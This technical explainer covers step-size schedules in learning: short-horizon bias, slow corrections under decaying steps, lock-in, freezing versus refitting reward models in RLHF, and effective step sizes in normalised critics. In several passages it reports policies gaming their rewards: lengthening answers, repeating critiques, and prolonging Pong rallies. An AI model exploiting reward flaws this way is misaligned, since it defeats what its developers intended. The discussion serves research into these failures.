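A learned step size can also shrink too early because the meta-learner optimizes the loss only a few steps ahead. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Lowering the step size quickly reduces the random fluctuation of the weights that respond most strongly to each observation, so the loss falls at once. But it also slows progress in the weights that respond weakly, which affects the loss noticeably only much later.

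For example, suppose two weights share a step size of 0.5. The first responds fully to each noisy observation, and its fluctuations add 0.167 to the loss. The second responds at 1% of that rate and adds 0.5 because it is still far from its target. After one step, halving the step size reduces the first weight's contribution by 0.042, to 0.125, and leaves the second's only 0.0025 higher than it would otherwise be. A meta-learner that optimizes only the next step's loss will therefore halve the step size. After 100 steps at the halved step size, though, the second weight still contributes 0.30, instead of the 0.18 it would contribute at the original step size. It is better to keep the step size large for those 100 steps and lower it afterwards.

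Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with 1,000 weights. They compared a schedule optimized for the loss after 250 steps with a greedy one, which used the step size and momentum that were best for the next step alone. The 250-step schedule kept the step size high for about 50 steps before lowering it and reached a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule lowered it almost immediately and ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best constant setting.

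Neural networks behaved similarly. Wu and colleagues fitted two decaying schedules for a small network that classified handwritten digits, one with a 100-step lookahead and one with a 20,000-step lookahead. After 20,000 steps, the training loss under the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times the loss under the other. They also adjusted the step size during training with a five-step lookahead. The step size soon fell to very small values from every starting point they tried, and a hand-tuned constant step size did better. When they removed the randomness by using the same batch of data for the whole lookahead, the step sizes became so large that training was unstable.

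The bias arises only when there is noise and the weights learn at very different speeds. Wu and colleagues proved that for a single weight with noise, choosing the best step size for the next observation is also best in the long run. Their formula has the same form as the Kalman filter's. In their quadratic problem, looking one step ahead is also optimal when there is no noise. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rigorous convergence analysis of a well-known one-step method, but its experiments used problems without noise, so it offers limited reassurance about the bias.

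IDBD is partly protected from short-horizon bias because each weight has its own step size. The weights in Wu and colleagues' quadratic problem don't interact, so separate step sizes would split it into 1,000 single-weight problems, and looking one step ahead is optimal for each. Separate step sizes help less in a neural network, where fast and slow directions usually involve many weights at once. IDBD's trace also retains the effect of older observations for longer when the step size is small, since it fades by only a fraction αx² per observation.

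The most direct reply to Wu and colleagues is to look further ahead. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, Micaelli and Storkey (2020) calculated the gradient of the final loss with respect to the step sizes over a run of about 10,000 steps. Such gradients are normally too noisy to use, so they made long stretches of training share one step size and averaged the gradients over each stretch. On a standard image classification task, their method clearly beat short-sighted ones. They add that short-sighted methods often get good results only because engineers choose the starting values by hand and make the meta-learner change them too slowly to get to the tiny step sizes it would otherwise reach.

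A longer horizon doesn't always help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports substantial gains on small datasets but little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, perhaps because training there gets stuck in similar places either way. The computation required also remains an obstacle. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes estimating the gradients from segments much shorter than the full run, even for learned optimizers, in which a trained network computes the weight updates.

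Micaelli and Storkey's method also has to finish a training run before it can improve the step sizes for the next one, and a critic that learns throughout an agent's life has only one run. MetaOptimize's discounted sum suits such a critic better, because the method updates step sizes during the run and the engineer can set the discount factor close to 1. The MetaOptimize paper recommends the method mainly for learners whose targets keep changing, but its first tests use fixed targets.

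## How long a late correction takes

An engineer who discovers a mistake late in training needs to know how much correct data it will take to remove it. For a step-size schedule fixed in advance, simple arithmetic gives the answer. Suppose the tiny reward model has trained on 10,000 samples and has settled at w = +1, and from then on every sample indicates −1. The gap is 2. After m more samples,

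w = −1 + 2P,

where P is the share of the gap that survives, the product of the factors 1 − α over those m samples. The sign of w flips when P falls below ½. Since P is roughly e⁻ˢ for a step sum of S, this takes a step sum of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

With a 1/n schedule, each factor is (n − 1)/n, so the product simplifies to P = 10,000/(10,000 + m). This reaches ½ after exactly 10,000 more samples, because the estimate is a plain average and it takes 10,000 samples of −1 to balance 10,000 samples of +1. With a step size of n^(−0.75), the step sum is about 4 × ((10,000 + m)^(1/4) − 10), which reaches 0.69 when m is about 710. With a constant step size of 0.01, P is 0.99ᵐ, and the flip takes 69 samples.

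| Step size | Samples until w changes sign | Samples until 99% of the gap is gone | Samples until w changes sign, if the correction starts after a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n^(−0.75) | about 710 | about 5,460 | about 22,100 |
| Constant 0.01 | 69 | about 460 | 69 |

With a step size of 1/n, correcting a mistake takes as long as the mistake has lasted. In the earlier example, IDBD started from a step size of 0.0001, the value of 1/n at the 10,000th sample, and closed half of the same gap in about 1,200 samples.

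### Slow and impossible corrections

Under 1/n and n^(−0.75), the correction always happens eventually, because both schedules meet the first Robbins–Monro condition, which requires the step sizes to sum to infinity. It may never happen under a schedule that ends at zero, because updates stop when the step size reaches zero.

Suppose the engineer plans a run of 10,000 samples in which the step size falls linearly from 0.01 to zero, and the correct data arrive only in the last tenth. The last 1,000 step sizes average 0.0005 and sum to 0.5, so the surviving fraction is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If w is still +1 after 9,000 samples, it ends near +0.21 without changing sign. More data after the planned end would change nothing, because the step size is then zero. If the correct data had started about 180 samples earlier, w would have ended just below zero.

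The next table repeats this calculation for other schedules with the same highest step size.

| Schedule over 10,000 samples | Step sum left for the last 1,000 | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | −1.00 |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last fifth | 2.5 | −0.84 |
| Linear to zero | 0.5 | +0.21 |
| Cosine to zero | 0.08 | +0.84 |

All the schedules except the constant one end at zero, but one of those three corrects most of the mistake and another corrects very little of it. A schedule's highest step size matters as much as its shape. Starting the linear schedule at 0.1 instead of 0.01 would give a step sum of 5, and w would end at −0.99. A run ten times as long, with the original step size and the same proportion of correct data, would have the same result. A schedule that ends at zero does guarantee that any error left at the end stays until someone raises the step size again.

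By the same arithmetic, a sample's weight in the final estimate is its own step size times the product of 1 − α over all later samples. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) uses this general formula. In the linear example, the weight peaks at sample 9,000, because later samples overwrite most of what earlier ones contributed and the last samples arrive when the step size is almost zero. The final 100 samples are 1% of the data but get only 0.5% of the weight.

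### Late data in language models

Bergsma and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. The standard optimizer for these models, AdamW, pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step, which makes the final weights a weighted average of past updates. They trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens (word fragments), a tenth of them from a mixture rich in computer code, and placed this tenth at a different point in each run. When the step size dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code was before the drop. The period just after the drop looks like the best time to learn because the loss on new text falls quickly then.

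When the step size decayed linearly to zero, Bergsma and colleagues' models best fitted the data they saw slightly before the end of training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports the same result and warns that the very end may be a poor place for the newest or highest-quality data. When Bergsma and colleagues continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model, placing the good data in the middle of the extra training worked better than placing it at the end, at all three peak step sizes they tried.

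This matters in practice because developers often save their best data for last. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from worst to best by an automatic quality score. Sorting clearly helped when the step size was constant, but the benefit shrank with decay, and shrank further when the decay lasted longer or ended at a lower step size. They recovered much of the benefit by letting the step size fall only to about a third of its peak, or by keeping it constant and averaging the last few saved copies of the model. Models trained with moderate decay, sorting and averaging scored 1.64% higher on standard tests than models trained in random order with the usual decay.

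*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that isolate the effect of the schedule. In one set, a model with 630 million parameters that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text was trained on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of them mathematical text. When the step size decayed throughout this second phase, saving all the mathematics for the end gave a higher final loss on mathematics than mixing it in earlier. With a constant step size, saving it for the end gave the lowest final loss. In all 19 sweeps over the timing of decay, the best results came from keeping the step size high after the new data arrived and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the remaining time.

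*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar effect in a smaller comparison. Raising the share of curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the step size had stayed constant until then. Under cosine decay, the model scored slightly below one trained without the extra curated data. The report's conjecture is that the step size had become too small for the model to adapt, and tests of this are planned.

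These experiments confirm, at close to the scale of real reward models, that late data have less influence when the step size decays. But they don't show that a wrong preference survives, because the models were learning to predict text and the late data mostly added to what they had already learned instead of contradicting it.

### Stalling before the answer

With real comparisons, a step of size α removes less than the fraction α of the error that the calculations so far assume. When w is +1 and people choose the longer answer 27% of the time, the average push is only −0.46, although the gap is −2. Moving w from +1 to 0 then takes step sizes that add up to 2.96 instead of 0.69. If we ignore random fluctuations, that takes about 300 comparisons at a constant step size of 0.01 and about 3,300 with n^(−0.75). With 1/n it takes about 183,000, because the number of samples has to grow by a factor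 of e^2.96, or about 19. In the linear schedule with correct data only in the last tenth, w would end at +0.78 instead of +0.21.

The push also weakens as w approaches −1, where it is about 0.2 times the remaining error. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) give a well-known example with the same ratio in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*. They minimise x²/10 starting from x = 1, without noise and with a step size of 1/j at step j. The slope is x/5, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 1/(5j). They prove that x stays above 0.8 × j^(−1/5), so over 1% of the starting gap remains after a billion steps. Each further tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many steps. A step size of 5/j would have reached the minimum in the first step.

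The schedule meets both Robbins–Monro conditions, so x converges to zero, but convergence is slow if the constant in front of 1/j is too small. Nemirovski and colleagues' guarantee of fast convergence for a step size of θ/j requires θ to exceed 1/(2c), where c measures how quickly the slope changes. Here c is 0.2, so θ must be above 2.5. An engineer who believed c was 1 would choose θ = 1 and get the slow run. In the tiny reward model with real comparisons, changing the step size from 1/n to 5/n cuts the number of samples until the sign flips from about 183,000 to about 8,100.

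For some functions, no constant is enough. If the loss is x⁴, the slope shrinks much faster than the error. By Nemirovski and colleagues' formula, a run that starts at x = 1/6 with a step size of 1/j keeps over 22% of its initial distance from the minimum after a billion steps. They recommend larger steps, proportional to 1/√j, and averaging the estimates to suppress the extra noise. The guaranteed rate is slower than the best case for 1/j, but a wrong constant worsens the guarantee only in proportion to the mistake.

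This problem is severe for critics. For a critic with a single situation, a step of size α removes only the fraction α(1 − γ) of the error. This table gives the number of updates needed to halve the error.

| Discount factor γ | Step size 1/n | Step size n^(−0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 530 | about 43 |
| 0.99 | about 7 × 10²⁹ | about 110,000 |

In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved that if the step size at time t is 1/tʷ, with w strictly between ½ and 1, the time Q-learning takes to converge grows polynomially in 1/(1 − γ). If the step size is 1/t, their bound grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and they give a simple example to show that no better analysis could remove the exponential. A critic trained with 1/t step sizes can therefore look settled, because its estimates hardly change from day to day, while most of its initial error remains.

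A larger constant in the step size helps here too. With γ = 0.99, a step size of 100/(100 + n) would halve the error in the one-situation example after 100 updates. The engineer knows γ, so this adjustment is easier to make than the one for an unknown loss. Bonnerjee and colleagues still say the usual step sizes for Q-learning lead to either persistent bias or prohibitively slow convergence, and this is part of their argument for linear decay.

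### Lock-in

An infinite step sum guarantees correction only if the data push the estimate towards the right answer from wherever it is. The single-weight reward model has this property as long as the people who compare answers judge independently of it. Suppose instead that they can see the model's scores and tend to defer to them. Their comparisons would then favour longer or shorter answers according to which the model already scores higher. A simple version of this sets the average push to w − w³, which is zero at −1, 0 and +1. Elsewhere, it moves the estimate towards whichever of −1 and +1 has the same sign, so both are stable resting points.

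Once the estimate w has settled near +1, only noise can move it to −1, and a shrinking step size limits the noise. If each push has noise of variance 1 and the step size is 1/n, the noise still to come after n samples has a total variance of about 1/n. After 10 samples its standard deviation is about 0.32, so an unlucky run could carry w past 0. After 10,000 samples it is 0.01, so the noise would have to add up to a hundred standard deviations to do the same, against a pull back toward +1. The resting point the model ends at therefore depends on chance in the early samples, and later data from the same source will almost never change it.

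*On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (Kamal, 2010) defines the lock-in probability as the probability that an estimate converges to a particular attractor (a stable resting point or set of points) once it has entered that attractor's domain of attraction, the region from which the average push leads there. Borkar had earlier shown that the chance of escape after n samples is at most a constant times the sum of the remaining squared step sizes, which is about 1/n for a 1/n schedule. Kamal proved that the chance shrinks much faster, roughly as e^(−c × n^(1/4)) for this schedule, if very large noise values are exponentially rare. Pushes from single comparisons meet this condition because they always lie between −1 and 1.

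Thoppe and Borkar (2015), in *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula*, sharpened this for single resting points. For a step size of 1/(n + 1)ᵖ with p above 0 and at most 1, the probability that the estimate fails to settle close to the resting point and stay there is at most of the order of

n^(1 − p/2) × e^(−C × n^(p/2))

for some positive constant C. The bound doesn't need the second Robbins–Monro condition, so it also covers schedules as slow as n^(−0.1). With a constant step size there is no permanent lock-in. Thoppe and Borkar compare that case to metastability in physics, where a system stays near one stable state for a long time although a better one exists.

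These bounds apply whether or not the estimate settles at the right point. Thoppe and Borkar note that when there are several stable attractors, the estimate has a positive probability of converging to any of them. They list ways to steer it, such as forcing it back into a chosen region whenever it leaves, or adding noise to explore until an outside source confirms that it has reached the right region. All of these require knowing in advance where the right answer lies, which is largely what the learning algorithm is meant to find.

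The theorems assume that the average push is a fixed function of the current estimate, that the noise averages to zero given the past, and that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. Thoppe and Borkar also need the push to be smooth near the resting point and to point back towards it from every direction. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) allows the average push to take a range of values at each point, and still finds that the later an estimate is near an attractor, the closer its chance of ending there is to 1. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise* (2016) covers data that depend on the learner's own state, as when a policy's choices determine what its critic is trained on. Some of its conditions clearly hold for linear learners, but it is unclear whether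 they hold for nonlinear ones.

For deep networks, the theory explains how lock-in could happen but can't predict when. The constants depend on the shape of the loss around the resting point, which nobody knows for a large reward model, so a developer can't calculate whether 10,000 comparisons are enough to lock in a preference or ten million are too few. The bounds also don't give the chance of entering a good region. Large networks tend to have connected sets of equally good weights instead of isolated resting points, which Thoppe and Borkar's theorem doesn't cover, though Kamal's version does allow sets. Most developers also use schedules that end at zero, which violate the assumption of an infinite step sum. A network trained on such a schedule stops wherever it is when the step size reaches zero, even if every remaining sample would push it towards a better answer.

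## Whether a reward model's target holds still

Most reward models never receive late samples, so the question of what those samples could still change doesn't arise. Developers train the model briefly, let its step size decay, and freeze it before training the policy. This is safe only if the correct scores stay the same as the policy changes.

### How developers train and replace reward models

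Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one such recipe in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their policy is a language model that compares two answers and writes a critique to justify its choice. Their reward model predicts how well that critique agrees with a human-written one. They train the reward model for three passes over the data, with a short warm-up, a peak step size of 0.00001 and cosine decay. In the frozen version, the reward model stops learning before policy training begins.

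A single pass through the comparisons is more common, as Lambert notes. But when the step size follows a cosine decay to zero, the last tenth of the comparisons have almost no effect on the model. Several passes avoid this because every comparison is also used while the step size is high, but they increase the risk of overfitting.

Some developers replace the reward model in rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which developers collect 25,600 new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each round. They then train a new reward model from the original starting weights on all the comparisons so far, and use it to train a new policy. With 200,000 comparisons, there are about eight rounds. Shorter rounds improve the policy more but require more training runs. Training on all the comparisons gives old and new ones equal weight,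 much as a 1/n step size does in a running average.

### Two kinds of movement

The right scores can change because people change their minds. Users who once liked thorough answers may start to find them tiresome, which makes last year's comparisons wrong. The right scores can also change while people's tastes stay the same, because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those in the comparisons.

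The tiny reward model shows how the policy can cause this. Suppose people like answers of 500 words best, and value an answer of L hundred words at −½(L − 5)². An answer of 450 words is then worth 1 more than one of 350 words, and an answer of 650 words is worth 1 less than one of 550. If the starting policy writes between 350 and 450 words, the model correctly learns w = +1 per hundred words from comparisons of those answers. Training the policy on that reward makes its answers longer, and once they are around 600 words, the correct w is −1, even though nobody's preferences have changed and every original comparison is still accurate.

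*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same argument in general form. It assumes that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the data. When the policy's answers change, a different approximation is generally best, and collecting unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers would not change that. The agent on the black and white squares had the same problem with its single weight. A larger reward model could represent the preference for 500 words, but with limited data, its scores for answers longer than any in that data would be guesses.

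*HPSv3++* (2026), which studies reward models for generated images, separates shifts in the target within one training run from the larger shifts between generations of image generators. When a policy trained against an older reward model, HPSv3, the spread of scores among images for the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which left the policy less to learn from. Part of this fall may be correct, because the images also became more alike. The developers retrained the reward model on 212,000 new human comparisons of images from a newer generator. When an update conflicted with the older comparisons, they removed the conflicting part. They also gave the reward model the policy's training iteration as an input, so it can score early and late images differently without further updates. Accuracy on the older benchmark rose from about 77% to 86.7%, although a newer underlying network may account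 for some of the gain.

If only the policy has changed, the old comparisons are still true, and it makes sense to retrain on all of them. If people's preferences have changed, a reward model that weights all the data equally is slow to adapt. As with a 1/n schedule, a preference learned over five equal rounds takes five more to cancel. The experiments below that compare frozen and refitted rewards all use an unchanging source of labels or examples, so they test only the effects of changes in the policy.

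### What policy training does to a frozen reward

Christiano and colleagues reported an early example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used a reward model fitted to human comparisons of short clips to train agents to play Atari games. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

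*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows in more detail how such a failure develops. Its method, PARED, learns a reward from examples of good answers instead of comparisons. It reduces every answer to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. A classifier learns to distinguish the examples from the policy's answers using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is one of the examples. The classifier has only 44 coefficients and a constant, so an engineer can see what it rewards.

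GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 examples, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own classifier. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained to imitate the examples. Wiliński and colleagues then trained it on the reward for another 1,250 steps, once with the classifier frozen after its first fit and once with the classifier refitted on every new batch of answers. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps, together with matching examples. Within the recent half, the weight fell by 10% for each step of age, as it does in a running average with a constant step size of 0.1. The refit was an ordinary logistic regression, so the classifier had no step-size schedule.

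With the frozen reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. Wiliński and colleagues also tracked the AUC, which here is the probability that a random example scores higher than a random answer from the policy. An AUC of 0.5 means the reward separates the two no better than chance. Under the frozen reward, the AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's answers outscored the examples about 92% of the time. With refitting, answers averaged about 648 tokens at the end, and the AUC was about 0.54.

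Length and its square had positive coefficients for both audiences, which explains why longer answers scored higher. For adults, these two terms alone add about 2.4 to the log-odds as answers grow from 574 to 1,480 tokens, enough to raise the classifier's probability that an answer is an example from 50% to 91%. The exact figure also depends on terms that multiply length by other features.

A language model then compared the trained policies with the original Qwen model, which had not been trained to imitate the examples. The table gives each policy's win percentage, excluding ties.

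| Policy at the start | Features in the reward | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After imitation | All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | All except length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Imitation alone had reached 79.0%, but further training on the frozen reward with all eight features undid most of that progress. In a direct comparison, the refitted policy beat the frozen one 84.2% of the time.

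Without length as a feature, the gap of almost 28 points shrinks to less than one, well within the margin of error. Refitting helped here because it corrected one exploitable feature. The policy found nothing comparable to exploit in the other seven in 1,250 steps, so the first fit was good enough for them. Length did no harm when its coefficients could change, since the refitted reward did well even with length included. An engineer who finds such a fault beforehand can remove it and freeze the reward with little loss in performance, but refitting also offers some protection against faults that nobody has found. Removing a feature is easy when there are only eight, but a large neural reward model takes the whole text as input, so an engineer can't simply delete length from it.

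The frozen reward was also unusually poor from the start. After imitation, the policy's answers were so similar to the examples that the first classifier in the refitted run had an AUC of only 0.52. The frozen classifier was fitted the same way, so it was probably little better than chance when its training stopped. When training started from the original model, the first AUC was 0.83. In that case, the answers stayed close to the examples in length even with a frozen reward, and a direct comparison between the frozen and refitted policies was inconclusive.

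PARED's target also moves by design, because the classifier has to separate the examples from whatever the policy currently writes, whereas a model of human preferences has no built-in dependence on the policy. The comparison of frozen and refitted rewards covers only one small language model, and the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

### How much refitting adds

Ackermann and colleagues tested refitting on the more usual kind of reward model, which learns from comparisons. A published reward model with 8 billion parameters took the place of human judges, so they could label comparisons cheaply and score the final policies by the same standard. After every 100,000 samples of policy training, they refitted their own reward model to the original comparisons, without new labels, and gave each comparison of answers a and b the weight

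weight = (π_now(a) × π_now(b)) / (π_start(a) × π_start(b))

Here π_now(a) is the probability that the current policy produces answer a, and π_start(a) is the same probability for the starting policy. A comparison therefore counts more when the policy has become more likely to give the answers being compared.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the final policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with a frozen reward model and 73.6% with two refits, averaged over three runs. Refitting also did better in the five other combinations of model and task, by 3 to 28 points, but with only one run each.

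Part of this gain comes from a change to the penalty that normally keeps the policy close to its starting point. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues centred the penalty on the current policy instead, which lets the policy move farther. In a separate single-run test, training with the frozen reward scored 59.6%, adding the new penalty raised the score to 67.5%, and the full method, which also refits the reward model, reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement in that test therefore required no refitting.

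The weights also differed very little in practice. Large weights make the fit noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and limited their range. A comparison whose answers had together become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more. The test didn't include a reward model refitted without weights, so some of the remaining gain may come from replacing one reward model with another that has different accidental errors.

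Wang and colleagues compared a frozen reward model with one that kept learning during policy training. Half of their data came with human critiques. Whenever the policy wrote new critiques for that half, another language model measured how well they agreed with the human ones, giving the reward model new labels without more human work. The frozen model's accuracy fell as the policy's critiques changed, while the updated model's accuracy held up. The resulting policies differed less. Updating raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 0.549 to 0.555 for a policy based on Qwen and from 0.627 to 0.636 for one based on Llama.

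### How fast to refit

Wang and colleagues also tried faster updates with the Qwen policy, which is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing step sizes for a reward model.

| Reward model during policy training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None, only a check that the policy chose the better answer | 0.535 |
| Frozen | 0.549 |
| Updated with step size 0.000005 | 0.555 |
| Updated with step size 0.00001, two passes per round | 0.541 |

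Slow updates worked best, and updating too fast was worse than not updating at all. The best step size was half the peak value from the reward model's initial training. But the differences were small, and the fastest version changed both the step size and the number of passes, so step size alone may not explain its worse result.

Ackermann and colleagues also found that refitting the reward model after every 100,000 samples gave better policies than refitting it after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because they reset the critic whenever the reward model changed. A new critic is inaccurate at first, so frequent refits leave the policy training on poor estimates for much of the run. This supports the argument that a policy needs a steady target, though the target only has to stay fixed between refits.

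Asghari and colleagues updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every batch of 64 simulated human choices. They report that earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then collapse. Reducing the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave a worse policy than their own method. They don't specify whether they reduced it for the reward model, the policy or both.

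Their solution changes only the policy update. Normally, the update raises or lowers an answer's probability according to the reward model's estimate of its chance of beating a rival answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to that number prevented the collapse at the original step size. This suggests that the way the policy learned contributed to the collapse at least as much as the reward model's speed did.

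With this change and a rule for choosing informative comparisons, training with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the result of freezing a reward model after 200,000. The approach combines continual updates, fresh answers from the current policy and better-chosen comparisons, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the updates.

### Evidence for freezing

The near tie in PARED without length is good evidence that a frozen reward can be sufficient. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) also supports freezing part of the reward system. Chu added a small learned term to the score of an ordinary reward model. The network that computes this term takes as input a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Chu took that representation either from a frozen copy of the starting model or from the policy as it trained.

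The variance of the added term over 1,000 training steps was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing policy. The final policies won 90.8% and 87.1% of comparisons, respectively, on a standard chatbot benchmark. The small network had stopped learning in both cases, but with the changing policy its inputs had changed since it was trained. The experiment shows that a reward can get worse when its inputs change by accident, but it doesn't test retraining the reward on new labels. A developer refitting a reward model could still keep its lower layers frozen to avoid such accidental changes.

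Refitting can also make results worse if the new labels are poor. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the policy's own answers with synthetic labels. On the summarisation task with the smallest policy, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for a frozen reward model, and its results varied far more between runs. It also did worse than the frozen reward model in two of the three other settings where they tried it.

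Refitting also doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a fault in the labels. In longer runs, Wang and colleagues' policy learned to repeat the same critique many times. Its measured agreement with human critiques rose, but it chose the better answer less often. Updating the reward model didn't prevent this, because the new labels contained the same fault. Wang and colleagues addressed the problem by instructing the language model that measured agreement to check for repetition first. A policy that influences its reward model's training data can create further problems of this kind.

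### An experiment on schedules

Most of these studies compare a hard freeze with refitting, and none compares decay schedules for a reward model that keeps receiving data. An experiment to compare schedules would start from one reward model, trained on perhaps 10,000 comparisons, and train the same policy several times. In every run, the same simulated judges would compare pairs of the current policy's answers after each round. These runs would differ only in the reward model's step size, which could be zero, a continued 1/n decay, a small constant, a larger constant, or a rise at the start of each round followed by decay. One more run would retrain the reward model from scratch on all the data, to separate the value of new comparisons from the effect of the schedule.

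The experiment would also need two versions of the judges. In one, their preferences would stay fixed, so only the policy's answers would change. In the other, the judges would switch halfway through from liking long answers to disliking them. The researchers would measure the quality of the final policy, the reward model's accuracy on current answers, and the number of comparisons it needs to stop rewarding length. To detect a difference of two percentage points between win rates near 85%, they would need repeated training runs and about 5,000 decided judgements per version, compared with about 700 for the refitted policy in PARED.

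In the single-weight model, if rounds are as long as those of Asghari and colleagues, a constant step size of 0.01 would correct the sign of w early in the first round after the judges switch. A 1/n schedule that had already used 10,000 comparisons would need more than seven rounds. A real network shares its weights among many features, so it could take more or less time.

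## Whether the step size or the network stops a critic learning

All the calculations so far take the step size from the engineer's schedule, but in a deep critic that number can be misleading. Suppose a critic's estimates have barely moved for weeks although its errors are still large. Three different causes could produce the same flat estimates. The schedule may have made the step size very small. The weights may have grown so large that an ordinary update hardly changes the network's output. Or the network may have deteriorated, for example because many of its units no longer respond to any input, in which case a larger step size doesn't help.

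An engineer can check the schedule by adding up the remaining step sizes. The other two causes are harder to find.

### How growing weights shrink the effective step size

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer doubles the signal, but the layer scales it back down, so the output stays the same. The output therefore depends on the direction of the vector of these weights, θ, but not on its length, ‖θ‖.

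Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define the effective step size of such a network as

α/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and

α/‖θ‖ for optimizers that normalise the gradient, as Adam roughly does.

Doubling the length of the weight vector cuts the effective step size to a quarter under plain gradient descent, and to half if the update's length stays fixed. For example, an update of length 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector of length 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees. If the vector has length 10, the same update turns it by only 0.57 degrees. Under plain gradient descent, the slope of the loss is also ten times smaller for the longer vector, so the update shrinks to 0.01 and turns it by just 0.057 degrees.

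The weights also tend to grow without anyone intending it. Changing only their length has no effect on the output, so the gradient always points at right angles to them, and by Pythagoras' theorem every update makes them a little longer. If the weights start at length 1 and each update has length α, then after n updates the effective step size is

α/√(1 + α²n)

With α = 0.01, the effective step size halves after 30,000 updates and falls to a tenth after 990,000. In the long run it approaches 1/√n, whatever the chosen step size. This is the power schedule with p = ½, so a critic trained with a constant step size may in effect have a decaying one. The calculation leaves out momentum and weight decay, the second of which limits the growth of the weights.

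Lyle and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial task. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for a set of photographs, then replaced the labels with new random ones, 500 times over. In networks with normalisation layers, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and the network got worse at learning new labels. But when they rescaled the weights to their original length after each set of labels, the network kept learning as well as a new one through hundreds of sets. Rescaling changes neither the network's outputs nor the direction of its weights, so the weights' length must have caused the decline.

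Without normalisation layers, the network also got worse as its weights grew, but in this case its gradients became unstably large. The formula for the effective step size doesn't apply to networks without these layers.

### Why hidden decay helped in one game and hurt across ten

Lyle and colleagues then removed the hidden decay from agents that play Atari games. Their method, Normalize-and-Project, puts a normalisation layer before each nonlinear step in the network and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their starting length. This keeps the schedule the network follows close to the one the engineer sets. They applied the method to Rainbow, an agent that chooses actions using its network's estimates of their value, so the critic largely determines the policy.

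Rainbow normally uses a constant step size, but its effective step size falls as its weights grow. This hidden decay helped the agent, even though its critic's targets keep moving. Holding the effective step size constant often made the agent worse, and in some games it hardly improved at all. Lyle and colleagues then decayed the step size explicitly, on a linear schedule from 0.0000625 to 0.000001. This reduction by a factor of about 60 roughly matches the average growth of the weights across games. Over 57 games, with four runs of each, the resulting agent beat standard Rainbow, Rainbow with normalisation layers alone, and the version with a constant effective step size.

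Lyle and colleagues also found that the timing of the decay mattered when they compared four schedule lengths on one third of the games. With fast decay, the agent improved quickly and then plateaued, while with decay over the whole run it started slowly and often improved sharply late in training. The best compromise was a decay that ended halfway through training. If the step size then stays at its minimum, the second half of training accounts for only about 3% of the sum of all step sizes. In several games the score rose sharply near the end of the decay, which suggests that the critic could learn some distinctions only with small steps. This is consistent with the case for decay.

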